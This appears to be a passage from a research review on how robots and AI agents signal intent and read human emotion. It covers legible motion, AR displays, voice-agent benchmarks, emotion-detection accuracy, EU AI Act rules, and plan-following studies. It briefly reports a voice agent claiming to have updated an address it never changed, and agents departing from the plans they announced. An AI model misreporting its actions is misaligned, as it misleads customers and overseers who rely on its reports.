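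To choose a path, a planner averages the probability of the true goal over the whole movement, giving more weight to the early part. Without a limit, this method favours larger and larger detours, as the last row of the table suggests. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how surprising the path could be. Novice users understood the robot's goal better when the path stayed within the limit, but beyond it they found the movement confusing and became less confident that they knew the goal. The formula assumes that the observer considers only the listed goals, but a person who sees a robot veer far to the left may decide that it is heading for something else or has broken down.

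In the experiments that introduced the distinction between predictability and legibility, participants watched the first part of a recorded reaching movement, guessed the goal and rated their confidence. The results confirmed that the two can conflict. In a 2015 follow-up, participants had to act on their guess about the robot's goal. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) reports that legible movement made the work more fluent and gave participants a stronger sense of collaboration. They preferred it to both predictable movement and movement that merely avoided obstacles.

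The same idea applies to the order of steps in a plan. A robot laying out either tea or coffee could begin with the cups, which both need. If it is laying out tea, it could instead begin with the teapot, which may take no longer and lets the person see that tea is coming.

Legible movement can also show which goal a robot has inferred for its user. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied robot arms that people with motor impairments steer with a joystick while the robot infers the target and helps. If two objects lie in almost the same direction, the user can't tell which one the robot has picked, and so keeps steering. In a simulation with 20 people, the researchers paused each trial halfway and asked which of two objects the robot had inferred as the target. With ordinary assistance, participants were right in 54% of trials, hardly better than guessing. They were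 right in 96% with moderately legible assistance and 99% with highly legible assistance.

Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible assistance reduced their joystick input by 27% but lengthened each reach from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. In the simulation, some participants found the most legible version too assertive and preferred the moderate one. Liu and colleagues didn't test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong. Legible movement should reveal the error sooner, but the robot also takes more control when it is confident, so the user might have to fight it.

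### Clutter, corridors and the wrong seat

An exaggerated path that works with two objects can mislead when there is a third. If we add a third object at (−3, 5) to the earlier example, the straight path gives the true goal a probability of 38%, more than either alternative. The exaggerated path through (−1.5, 2) gives it only 34% and gives the new object 52%, because the swing to the left that ruled out one wrong object also points toward the new one.

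Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Clutter*, had 40 people watch Baxter robots reach for one of 5 objects in a row or one of 20 objects bunched together. Participants' guesses were much further from the target in the cluttered set-up, partly because 20 objects leave more ways to be wrong however the arm moves. The comparison of two planning methods is more informative, because they did equally well with 5 objects, but the method that steered away from other objects did better with 20. A test with a few neatly arranged objects therefore can't show which method will work in clutter.

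Observers also miss movements that happen outside their view. In *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni simulated a robot waiter approaching one of two restaurant tables. They planned a separate path for the diner in each of five seats, giving most weight to movements near the centre of that diner's view. On one approach, one diner could see the robot 41% of the time when it took a standard legible path, and the whole time when it took the path planned for that diner. In an online study with 300 people, viewers who couldn't see the whole room correctly identified the robot's table for longer before it arrived when it took the path planned for their seat. Viewers did worse with paths planned for other seats than with their own.

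Movement is not always an honest signal, because a robot's owner may want only certain observers to understand it. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that makes a path clear to friendly observers and misleading or ambiguous to hostile ones. To mislead, the planner uses the same formula with a decoy in place of the true goal. In the two-goal example, a robot bound for the goal on the left could first pass through (1.5, 2). An observer would then assign a 70% probability to the goal on the right, and the trip would be 26% longer than the straight one.

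In a corridor, people may need to know which side a robot will pass on rather than where it is going. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk back and forth along a hallway 2 metres wide while a robot came the other way. The participants could all tell that the robot was heading for the far end, but they didn't know which side it would take.

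Goyal and colleagues compared five ways of steering an agent past a person. Two chose a side in response to the person's movement and made the choice obvious. A third chose a side at random and also made it obvious. The fourth made the agent's destination easy to infer, and the fifth only avoided collisions. For each encounter, they measured how long before the closest point the agent and the person were on course to pass at a comfortable distance.

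| How the robot steered | Seconds in hand | Robot's share of the avoiding | Rated competence (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced the side that was emerging | 1.63 | 23% | 5.75 |
| Predicted the person's side and took the other | 1.16 | 19% | 5.66 |
| Signalled a side chosen at random | 1.22 | 18% | 5.05 |
| Only avoided collisions | 0.28 | 14% | 5.05 |
| Made its destination legible | 0.08 | 9% | 4.62 |

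To make its destination clear, the robot drove straight down the middle, and participants complained that it ignored them. The robot that chose a side at random is the most useful comparison, because it couldn't have gained by being accommodating. It kept to people's usual passing side only about half the time, yet it settled encounters almost a second earlier than the robot that only avoided collisions. Only the two robots that adapted received higher competence ratings, so participants seem to have valued being given room as much as being shown the plan.

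Another 45 people did the same task while listening to a spoken passage and answering questions about it on a phone. Clear signalling still settled encounters 1.0 to 1.5 seconds earlier. But these participants did not rate the robots differently, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the benefit.

### Drawing the path

Graphics can show a robot's entire route before it moves. Augmented reality (AR) does this by adding computer images to a person's view of the real world, usually through a headset. *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* describes an early system by Rosen, Whitney and colleagues that showed people where a robot arm was about to move. In a test with 32 people, the system made their judgments 16% more accurate and 62% faster than the comparison display.

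*Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality* (Walker, Hedayati and colleagues, 2018) describes several AR cues for people sharing a room with a drone, which has no face or arms to gesture with. One cue turned the drone into a large floating eye that looked where it was going. Another, NavPoints, drew the drone's planned route in the air, and this worked best. The eye showed only the drone's direction, while the drawn route also showed its timing, its turns and where it would stop.

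An AR display can help people because it gives them more information, or because of where it puts that information. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* by giving everyone the same information and varying only how they saw it. Thirty people worked with a four-legged robot in a cluttered room that stood in for a collapsed building. The robot searched for places that needed help, and the participants followed to do a task at each. Half wore AR glasses that showed red arrows on the floor marking the next 4.5 metres of the robot's path. The other half saw the same arrows on a phone map.

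The researchers interrupted the task three times to ask participants about the robot and the surroundings, including hazards such as a remote-controlled car, an obstacle overhead and a person walking by. AR users were better at basic facts about the robot, such as where it was, but no better at understanding what it was doing or predicting what it would do next. They were also no more aware of their surroundings. Eye tracking suggested this was because the glasses freed them from looking down at a map, but they looked at the virtual graphics instead of the room. With 30 people, the study could have missed small gains, but it does not support the common argument that AR keeps people safer because their eyes are up.

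A headset also informs only the person wearing it, whereas a projector on the robot can draw arrows on the floor for everyone nearby. *Spatial augmented reality as a method for a mobile robot to communicate intended movement* (Coovert et al., 2014) found that people could tell a robot's next moves from projected arrows and a simple map. Projection is now used for more than navigation. *ProjecTA* (2026) describes a robot teaching assistant that projects graphics onto its surroundings while leading tours. Projected images need a suitable surface, and bright sunlight washes them out.

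### Messages on the outside of a car

Pedestrians often look at a driver's face before they step into the road. An automated car may have nobody in the driving seat, so designers have proposed external displays such as light strips, text or symbols on the car. Li and colleagues describe Debargha Dey's classification of these displays by what they communicate, where they appear and whom they address. The message might be that the car is yielding, driving, starting to move or standing still. It could appear on the car, the road surface, roadside equipment or a pedestrian's phone, and it could be for one person, several particular people or anyone who sees it.

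Much of the difficulty is that people other than the intended recipient can see a message. If a car stops for a woman on the left and displays "WALK", a cyclist on the right can read it too, and so can a child about to cross the next lane, where another car isn't stopping. "I AM STOPPING" is safer, because it describes only the car and leaves pedestrians to judge the rest of the road. Colours can also be ambiguous. A green light on the front of a car could mean that the pedestrian may go or that the car is going.

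People can also learn to rely too much on a display. In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019) put 18 people on a virtual street, where some met cars with incorrect displays. Participants trusted the displays highly from the start. A wrong message sharply reduced their trust and feeling of safety, but both recovered quickly. In a larger simulator experiment, *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2022), Kaleefathullah and colleagues let people get used to an accurate display, then showed them a car that signalled it would yield but didn't. Some participants stepped into the road.

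Simulated cars can't hurt anyone, so people may take more risks with them than with real ones. But the sequence in these experiments would be normal in real use. If a display is right 999 times in 1,000, pedestrians get almost no practice in noticing the exception and have good reason to stop checking whether the car is slowing down.

### Pointing at the right word

Some messages make sense only when two channels, such as speech and gesture, are combined. In 1980 Richard Bolt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated "Put-that-there", in which a user sat facing a wall-sized display with a position sensor on one wrist and moved coloured shapes around by talking and pointing. The command "put that there" doesn't name the object or the place, so the program had to identify them from where the user was pointing when they said "that" and "there".

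A program can use timing to match each gesture to the word it goes with. Speech recognition takes a moment, so by the time the program has recognised "that", the hand may already be moving towards "there". The program therefore needs to record the time of every word and every hand position, and look up where the hand was when the user said the word. But a program that checks only that moment will miss some users' gestures. Sharon Oviatt pointed out in *Ten Myths of Multimodal Interaction* (1999) that users often don't gesture and speak at the same time, and may finish one before they start the other.

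An agent that points while speaking has to time its gestures to match its words. When people talk, the main stroke of a gesture usually falls on the word it belongs to or just before it. Suppose a robot says "take this box and leave that one" at two and a half words per second. "This" and "that" are 1.6 seconds apart, so if the arm is 1.6 seconds late, the robot points at the first box as it says "that", and the person takes the wrong one. If the arm needs 0.8 seconds to rise, it has to start two words before "this", so the program must either have settled the wording by then or delay the sentence.

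Animated characters don't have heavy arms to move, but they still need to time their gestures. In the late 1990s, Justine Cassell and colleagues built Rea, a life-sized on-screen estate agent who combined speech with gaze and hand gestures. Researchers call such characters embodied conversational agents. Newer systems learn to generate gestures from recordings of people talking. In the GENEA Challenge 2022, which compared several of these systems, viewers rated some of the generated movement as more human-like than recorded human movement, but found that it fit the speech far less well. An avatar can therefore move naturally without its gestures helping to convey its message.

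Language models have made it much easier for agents to express their intent in words. MICoBot, the housework robot, negotiates in ordinary sentences and then does its share of the work. For robots in physical contact with people, *CoRI* (2025) uses a model that handles images and text to turn a planned movement into a short statement for the person. This matters in care tasks because a person being shaved by a robot can't watch its whole arm. The robot still has to decide when to speak and where its arm should be when it does.

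### Voice agents on the telephone

On the telephone, an agent cannot use gesture, movement or pictures. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliably voice agents handle customer-service calls. The benchmark has 278 tasks for an online shop, an airline and a telecoms company, such as exchanging a jigsaw puzzle and correcting an address. A simulated customer phones the agent. To succeed, the agent must leave the company's database in the correct final state and give the customer the information the task requires.

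Each agent took calls in two conditions. "Clean" calls had clear American voices, no background noise and no interruptions. "Realistic" calls had varied accents, background noise, brief audio dropouts, and customers who interrupted, coughed or spoke to someone else in the room. The models came out between December 2025 and February 2026, and all three companies have since released newer ones.

| | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
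|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks completed, clean calls | 31% | 49% | 51% |
| All tasks completed, realistic calls | 26% | 35% | 38% |
| Shop tasks completed, clean calls | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| Shop tasks completed, varied accents only | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| Responded or gave way when it should | 69% | 100% | 83% |
| Turns in which it cut the customer off | 21% | 14% | 84% |
| Ignored sounds and remarks not meant for it | 54% | 6% | 57% |

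GPT-5, working in text with time to reason, completed 85% of the same tasks. That comparison makes speech look worse than it is, because the voice agents had to answer at once. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason before it answers, completed 54%, only three points more than the best voice agent on clean calls. Much of the gap therefore comes from the lack of time to reason, and the rest from noise, accents and the rhythm of conversation. Differences of a few points mean little, since xAI's score on shop tasks rose by four points when the researchers added only interruptions and similar behaviour.

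Two reviewers examined 91 failed calls. The most common obstacle was proving the customer's identity, because the agents misheard names and email addresses even when customers spelled them out. Everything else in the call depended on this step. In another failure, an agent said, "I've updated your shipping address", but had not sent any command to change it. A customer on the phone has no way to notice this, whereas a website would still show the old address.

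### Reinforcement, conflict and missing channels

Li and colleagues summarise the strengths and weaknesses of each channel. Visual signals show locations precisely but are hard to pick out in cluttered surroundings. Sound reaches people who are looking elsewhere, but noise can drown it out and repetition makes it irritating. Vibration reaches one person privately but can't express much.

Combining channels helps most when they fail in different circumstances. Suppose a robot's spoken warning reaches 80% of the people it passes and its light reaches 70%. If the failures are unrelated, only 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, miss both. But someone who wears headphones and stares at a phone misses both for related reasons, so the actual share will be higher. For that person the robot has to slow down or signal through its movement, which still helped distracted walkers in Goyal and colleagues' hallway study.

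Channels also help when each supplies a different part of the message, as speech and pointing did for Bolt's users. Autumn Hostetter's meta-analysis *When do gestures communicate?* (2011) found that gestures help listeners moderately on average, and help more when they add to the words than when they repeat them. Lohse and colleagues (2014) had a robot give people directions with or without gestures. The gestures improved recall and reduced perceived workload when the route was difficult, but made no difference when it was easy.

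Repeating information in a second channel is useful when the first is unreliable. After a customer spells out an email address, for example, a voice agent could text back what it heard so the customer can quickly spot a wrong letter. This grounding in a second modality would address the most common obstacle in τ-Voice.

People may not notice when channels conflict. Cassell, McNeill and McCullough (1999) had listeners watch someone tell a story with gestures that didn't match the words. When the listeners retold the story, they included information that had appeared only in the gestures. They had apparently merged the two versions. Someone working with a robot that says "left" and points right might also merge the two and confidently remember either direction.

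A conflict between a signal and movement is more dangerous, as when a car displays that it is yielding but doesn't slow down. Pedestrians are usually safer if they trust the movement, because braking is part of yielding and the display only announces it. Designers can make such conflicts rarer by basing all signals and movement on the current plan. If a robot recalculates its route around a trolley but its projector shows the old arrow for another second, bystanders may step into its new path. The projector should go blank until the new route is ready.

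A signal doesn't help if people don't know what it means. Hart and colleagues (2020) compared two signals a robot could use to show which way it would go in a hallway. People got in its way less often when it turned its gaze than when it used indicator lights like a car's. People are used to reading where someone is looking, but few pedestrians expect an indicator light at waist height indoors.

A message sent through only one channel excludes some people. A blind pedestrian cannot see a light strip on a car, and may not hear the car either if it is electric, because electric cars are quiet. A deaf colleague misses a robot's spoken warning. A text display only helps people who can read the local language, and a coloured light only helps those who can tell red from green. A visitor without a headset cannot see AR arrows.

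Partial exclusion is harder to detect because the system appears to work. In τ-Voice, varied accents alone cut xAI's success rate on shop tasks from 48% to 30%, while Google's hardly changed. The accents came from synthetic voices, so the exact figures may not carry over to real callers. But a company that tested only with clear American speech would have rated xAI's agent slightly ahead of Google's, even though it was well behind for customers with other accents. A text chat solves the problem for many of these customers, but not for those who phoned because they can't see the screen.

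## Can agents read people's emotional states well enough to act on them?

People also signal to agents, often without meaning to. A hurried voice or a curt reply is evidence of how a person feels, and an agent that interpreted it correctly could better choose what to say and when to say it.

Suppose the calendar assistant's owner has to give a presentation in 20 minutes, and the supplier asks to move Thursday's call again. An assistant that took her mood into account would go through four steps:

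1. It collects signals from her face, voice, words or body. She is speaking faster than usual and answering in one or two words.
2. It converts the signals into a representation of emotion, such as "unpleasant and highly aroused".
3. It infers how likely it is that she is stressed, say 70%.
4. It changes what it says or when it says it.

At the last step, the assistant could cut a paragraph about the supplier's week down to "Supplier wants 5 instead of noon on Thursday. OK?" It could hold the message until after the presentation, if the supplier can wait. Or, if it is unsure, it could follow Horvitz's reasoning and ask whether she wants to deal with a scheduling question now or later. The presentation is in her calendar, though, so the assistant has a good reason to wait even without analysing her voice.

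Some systems represent emotions as named categories, such as anger or fear. Others use scales, usually valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal, also called activation (calm to excited). Categories are easier to act on, but someone has to decide which ones exist, and researchers have used anywhere from six to 34. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* describes how different methods produce very different numbers. Using two scales avoids that choice but loses some distinctions. For example, fear and anger are both unpleasant and aroused, but a frightened customer needs a different reply from an angry one.

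### What a scowl indicates

Many emotion detectors assume that each basic emotion has its own facial expression. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett et al. (2019) reviewed the evidence on whether people reliably make the predicted face when they feel an emotion, and whether they make it only then. They found the evidence for the assumption weak.

On average, people made the predicted face in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report* quotes Lisa Feldman Barrett as saying that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives 30%. At either rate, a detector that looked for scowls would miss most anger.

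An agent that reads scowls as anger would also raise false alarms, since people scowl when they are concentrating. Barrett et al. couldn't say how often this happens in general, because most studies don't report how often people make an expression without feeling the emotion linked to it. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 produced the smile that researchers associate with genuine happiness. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than how happy a fighter said he was. Measuring the body doesn't solve the problem either, because in anger the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating, can go up, go down or stay the same.

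Researchers disagree about whether emotions reliably produce the facial expressions predicted for them. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when they included partial ones. The correlation between the intensity of the emotion and the intensity of the expression was 0.30. They concluded that the six classic emotions do not reliably produce their predicted expressions. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply based on the same analyses, argues that they do, because the association is larger than 76% of the combined effects reported in personality and social psychology.

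Both can be right because they apply different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable for a psychological theory, but it means facial expressions account for only 9% of the variance in reported emotion. An agent judging one person at one moment needs a much stronger correlation.

Some larger studies have found more regularity, but in averages rather than in individuals. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used 2,185 evocative videos and thousands of people's reactions to them. Facial movements predicted the average experience of each video very accurately, but individuals varied a great deal. An assistant with one owner can't remove this variation by averaging many viewers' faces.

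An agent can, however, learn how one person behaves over time. In *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions*, a study of tennis players, the intensity of a player's feelings and expressions rose and fell together, with correlations of 0.58 after won points and 0.64 after lost ones. A tennis match gives players strong feelings and little reason to hide them, so the correlations would probably be lower in an office. Barrett et al. also recommend studying individuals closely, combining the face with posture, voice, bodily measurements and the situation. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the researchers who replied in a commentary also wanted to measure more than the face. Neither side's position supports using a camera to identify a stranger's emotion from the face alone.

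### Agreeing with observers or with the person

A developer can test an emotion detector against what observers think someone feels or against what that person reports feeling. Most tests use observers, because their labels are easier to collect. In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) point out that many emotion-recognition experiments used posed faces. Someone who wrinkles their nose because a photographer asked them to isn't necessarily disgusted, so the "correct" answer is only the one most viewers give. Even a perfect score on such photographs wouldn't show that a detector can identify what someone feels.

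The difference is large. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on podcast recordings labelled by observers, then tested them on MuSE, a collection of unscripted monologues about two minutes long. The speakers had rated their own emotions after each monologue, and observers had rated short segments. The scores below measure agreement, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none.

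| Model and scale | Agreement with observers | Agreement with speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Voice model, activation | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Voice model, valence | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Text model, activation | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Text model, valence | 0.64 | 0.31 |

The voice model's estimates of activation matched the observers' ratings fairly well but were almost unrelated to what speakers reported. The observers' own activation ratings didn't agree with the speakers' either (−0.04), and for valence the agreement was 0.30. More training on observers' labels would therefore make the model better at reproducing the observers' mistakes. This is a serious problem for detecting stress, which differs from sadness or boredom mainly in activation.

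Predictions of valence were more accurate when the subject mattered to the speaker. The language model gpt-oss-20B's predictions had an agreement of 0.8 with speakers' own ratings for the most personally significant monologues, but near zero for the least significant. The same model had also judged how significant each monologue was, and the researchers checked only a tenth of those judgments by hand, so the pattern needs confirming. If it holds, an agent will read valence more accurately when someone is talking about a bereavement than when they are rescheduling a meeting.

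Milder feelings are easy to miss in writing too. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared how customers labeled their own emotions in service chats with how outsiders labeled them. Some messages that customers marked as annoyed looked neutral to the outsiders.

Self-reports aren't a perfect standard either. Barrett et al. note that people can be unaware of an emotion or unable to put it into words. But when the owner says she is calm and the assistant's model classifies her as stressed, the assistant has no independent measurement to show that the model is right.

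### Voice models mostly rely on the words

Many voice assistants now process sound directly, so they could in principle use tone as well as words. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, tested whether eight such models do. They made four spoken versions of each of 353 questions and tasks, combining neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated synthetic voice. They asked each model to ignore the content and label the voice.

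When the wording was neutral, no model labelled the frustrated voice as frustrated in more than 3.1% of clips. Ten people listened to excerpts from 50 of the tasks and judged correctly 65.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models scored between 48% and 50% on the same excerpts.

Seven of the eight models did detect strong anger performed by actors, in 73% to 100% of recordings. Frustrated wording also raised the share of clips the models called frustrated by 41 to 75 percentage points, even though they had been told to judge only the voice. So the models will detect frustration when a customer complains in words, but they will probably miss it when a customer says "could you check that again?" in a frustrated tone. The synthetic voices conveyed only mild frustration, so real customers may be easier to read.

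Luo and colleagues were able to examine the internal states of two of the models. A simple classifier applied to the part of each model that processes sound could pick the frustrated clip from a pair 67% of the time for one model and 69% for the other. Its accuracy fell to 61% and 54% when it was applied at the point where each model produces its answer. The models therefore pick up some information about tone but largely fail to use it.

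Other tests also suggest that models get most of their information about emotion from the words. *Beyond Text* (2026), a thesis, trained three LLaMA language models to name the emotion in IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations. Using only the transcripts, the models scored between 68 and 72 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed and wrongly assigned emotions. Adding written descriptions of how the speaker sounded raised the two smaller models' scores by about 3.5 points and barely changed the largest model's score. Actors usually make their voice match their lines, so the words may reveal more in such a test than on a real call.

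Models with similar overall accuracy can behave differently when voice and words conflict. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) gave the same transcripts to GPT-5.2 and to an audio-capable model, gpt-audio-1.5. Their accuracy differed by at most 1.5 points. Yet on one of three datasets, the audio-capable model made fewer errors on clips where voice and words conflicted, while GPT-5.2 showed no such pattern.

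*EmoS* (2026) tests a broader range of skills with spoken material, including understanding and managing emotions. People averaged 84.8%, GPT-4o-Audio 54.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 53.6% and random guessing 26.4%. Both models are older, so current ones may have narrowed the gap with people.

Some benchmarks make the task easier than it is in practice. *AV-EMO-Reasoning* (2025), which combines sound and video, uses only four emotion categories (neutral, happy, angry and sad) because people agree on these most. It covers subtler variation with separate scales and human ratings. But an agent that has to decide whether to interrupt someone needs to recognise states such as mild irritation, which the four categories leave out.

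### People whom detectors misread

Culture affects how strongly people show an emotion more than it affects what their expressions mean. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found similar meanings for 21 of 28 dimensions of facial expression. The review *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* found that spontaneous expressions were largely consistent across cultures, but people in East Asian groups tended to tone theirs down. A detector with one threshold for everyone would therefore miss more distress among people who express it less strongly.

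People don't always agree on what a facial expression means. Barrett et al. describe studies in which Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpreted a wide-eyed, gasping face, the supposed sign of fear, as a threat to attack.

Emotion models can also misread dialect. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested them on African American Vernacular English. The better models usually agreed more with annotators from outside the dialect's community than with those inside it, though not for love. A company that tested the models against outsiders' labels would have counted this agreement as accuracy.

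*CO-VADA* (2025) summarises evidence that speech systems work less well for some accents, for children and older people, and for people with speech disorders such as dysarthria. An agent that mishears words may also misjudge the emotion it infers from them. Facial expressions can mislead an agent too. Dawel and colleagues describe patients with neurological damage who can smile on purpose but don't smile spontaneously when pleased. A system that took an unmoving face for displeasure would misread these patients.

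### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector of distress has 85% sensitivity, so it flags 85% of distressed people, and 85% specificity, so it leaves 85% of the others unflagged. That would be far better than the human listeners did with frustrated voices. A company uses it on 2,000 conversations, and in 5% of them the customer is distressed.

| | Distressed | Not distressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
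| Alarm | 85 | 285 | 370 |
| No alarm | 15 | 1,615 | 1,630 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Only 85 of the 370 alarms (23%) are right. The detector wrongly flags a small share of the people who aren't distressed, but they outnumber distressed people 19 to 1. If 1% of customers were distressed, 5% of alarms would be right. If half were distressed, as might happen on a crisis line, 85% of alarms would be right. A company therefore can't assume that a figure measured on a balanced test set will hold for ordinary customers.

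The human listeners in Luo and colleagues' study labelled 56% of frustrated voices and 25% of neutral ones as frustrated. At those rates, if 5% of callers were frustrated and the rest neutral, only about 11% of the callers labelled frustrated would actually be frustrated.

Whether it is good enough for 23% of alarms to be correct depends on what the agent does next. With 285 false alarms for every 85 correct ones, Horvitz's rule implies that acting is worthwhile only if missing a distressed person is at least 3.4 times as bad as bothering someone who is fine. Sending a slightly shorter message easily meets that standard because it does almost no harm to a calm customer, but calling a relative or telling a manager might not.

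The company could set a stricter threshold. If the detector then caught only 50 of the 100 distressed customers but wrongly flagged just 19 of the others, 72% of its alarms would be correct, but it would miss 50 distressed people instead of 15. Waiting for a second alarm would raise the share of correct alarms to 63% if the errors were independent. They often aren't, because someone whose normal voice the detector classifies as tense will set it off every time.

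None of these tests measured whether people benefited when an agent adapted to their inferred emotions. MICoBot's estimate of people's willingness to help, based on the mood of the conversation, made almost no difference in simulations. A convincing trial would compare an agent that adapts to inferred stress with one that always writes short messages and another that waits whenever the calendar shows a deadline. If the simpler agents did as well, the agent would not need to analyse the user's voice.

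### What European law allows

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so the definition doesn't cover an agent that only reads typed messages. Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions under the Act, so a system that detects whether a pilot or driver is sleepy isn't covered by the ban.

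An employer in the EU can't give its staff a calendar assistant that listens for anger or frustration in their voices, even if the aim is only to time its messages better. The safety exception is narrow and, under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, doesn't cover general monitoring of stress at work.

Emotion recognition outside these settings is generally legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk, which brings further duties. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and moved some of its dates.

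| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems, including permitted emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |

Article 113 of the *EU AI Act* sets the date of the ban, and the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. The law firm VdA reports that the date for the duty to inform did not change. The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), so companies have 16 more months to comply.

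The ban conflicts with part of the 2019 roadmap. One of CRA's scenarios for 2040 describes a retraining course in which an AI system models students' emotional states to understand their engagement and predict who might drop out. Under the ban, a European college couldn't use cameras or microphones to do this.

### Telling people what the agent inferred

The duty to inform requires telling people that a system is operating, but not telling someone that the agent has just classified her as angry. There is a good case for telling her anyway, because she can correct a mistake only if she knows about it. In Clark and Brennan's account, an inferred emotion that the agent hasn't told her about isn't common ground, however confident the agent is.

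On the other hand, an agent that says "You sound stressed" can irritate someone who isn't stressed or embarrass someone who is, especially in front of colleagues. Team Agent's private message about a sarcastic joke made one employee feel obliged to seem cheerful. If an agent using the detector above announced every alarm, it would tell 285 calm people that they seemed distressed.

The assistant could instead mention what it observed and what it did: "Your last few replies were short, so I've kept this brief. Do you want the details?" The owner can confirm or reject this without discussing her feelings. It also works in cultures where people are less inclined to guess others' feelings. Barrett et al. report that Himba and Hadza participants, in Namibia and Tanzania, often described a face by what the person was doing, such as "looking". But if the assistant delayed a message because it estimated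 that she was stressed, it should say so when she asks why the message was late. "It wasn't urgent" would be an unfaithful explanation even if it were true.

Disclosure matters more when the agent's interests differ from the person's. An assistant can use an estimate of someone's stress to decide when to stay quiet, but a shop's agent can use the same estimate to find when a customer is least likely to compare prices. The AI Act separately bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but an overpriced purchase may not count as significant harm.

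Poor accuracy does little to protect customers here. If only 23% of a detector's alarms are correct, they are a bad basis for judging any one customer, but a seller only needs to do better than chance. If the shop sent an offer to 370 customers at random, it would reach about 18 distressed people. If it sent the offer to the 370 the detector flagged, it would reach 85, and none of them could tell from the offer why they had received it.

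## Do agents carry out the plans they announce?

In 2026 several groups compared what agents announced with logs of what they did, and the results seem to conflict. Agents that announced a single decision almost always acted on it, while those that announced a plan with several steps often departed from it.

### One decision, carried out at once

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had AI agents play simulated Texas Hold'em poker. Some of them reasoned in writing, put their decision (fold, check, call or raise) on a labelled line, and then sent their action to the game. The action contradicted the labelled decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. DeepSeek's figure covers only the 62% of its responses that included the label.

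Wang also tried a cruder method, using a program that ignored the label and searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise". It reported contradictions in 26.4% of cases for Claude and 22.0% for Gemini. The program took the last phrase it found, so it recorded "I should call, though with a better hand I should raise" as a decision to raise. This method produced most of the apparent inconsistency. Whether the agents' reasoning supported their decisions is a separate question.

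Bidding agents also usually followed their plans. In *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026), agents wrote a short plan and then bid in an auction. When the plan named a dollar amount, the bid matched it almost exactly, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 across four families of older models. Plans with or without a dollar amount could also show whether the agent intended to bid below, at or above the item's value to it, and the bid matched that intention in 83% to 98% of cases.

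The announcements were good predictions of what the agents would do, but many of the plans were bad. The winner paid only the second-highest bid, so the best strategy was to bid exactly what the item was worth. The most common plan was to bid slightly less to keep a profit, which makes sense only when winners pay their own bids.

### Plans with several steps

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested three models on four benchmarks: household tasks in a simulated home (ALFWorld), real software bugs to fix (SWE-bench Verified), and tasks on websites (Mind2Web and WebArena). In the basic set-up, the agent wrote a plan and kept it in view while a ReAct loop chose one action at a time. Nothing in the software made the agent follow the plan.

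A rule-based checker counted a plan as preserved if the agent carried out every scorable step in the announced order, even if it did other things in between. The table shows the percentage of plans preserved, rounded to whole numbers.

| Benchmark and model | All plans | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 27 | 53 | 37 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
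| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 | 24 | 67 | 37 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma 4 | 22 | 92 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 | 45 | 73 | 39 | 31 | 10 | 6 |
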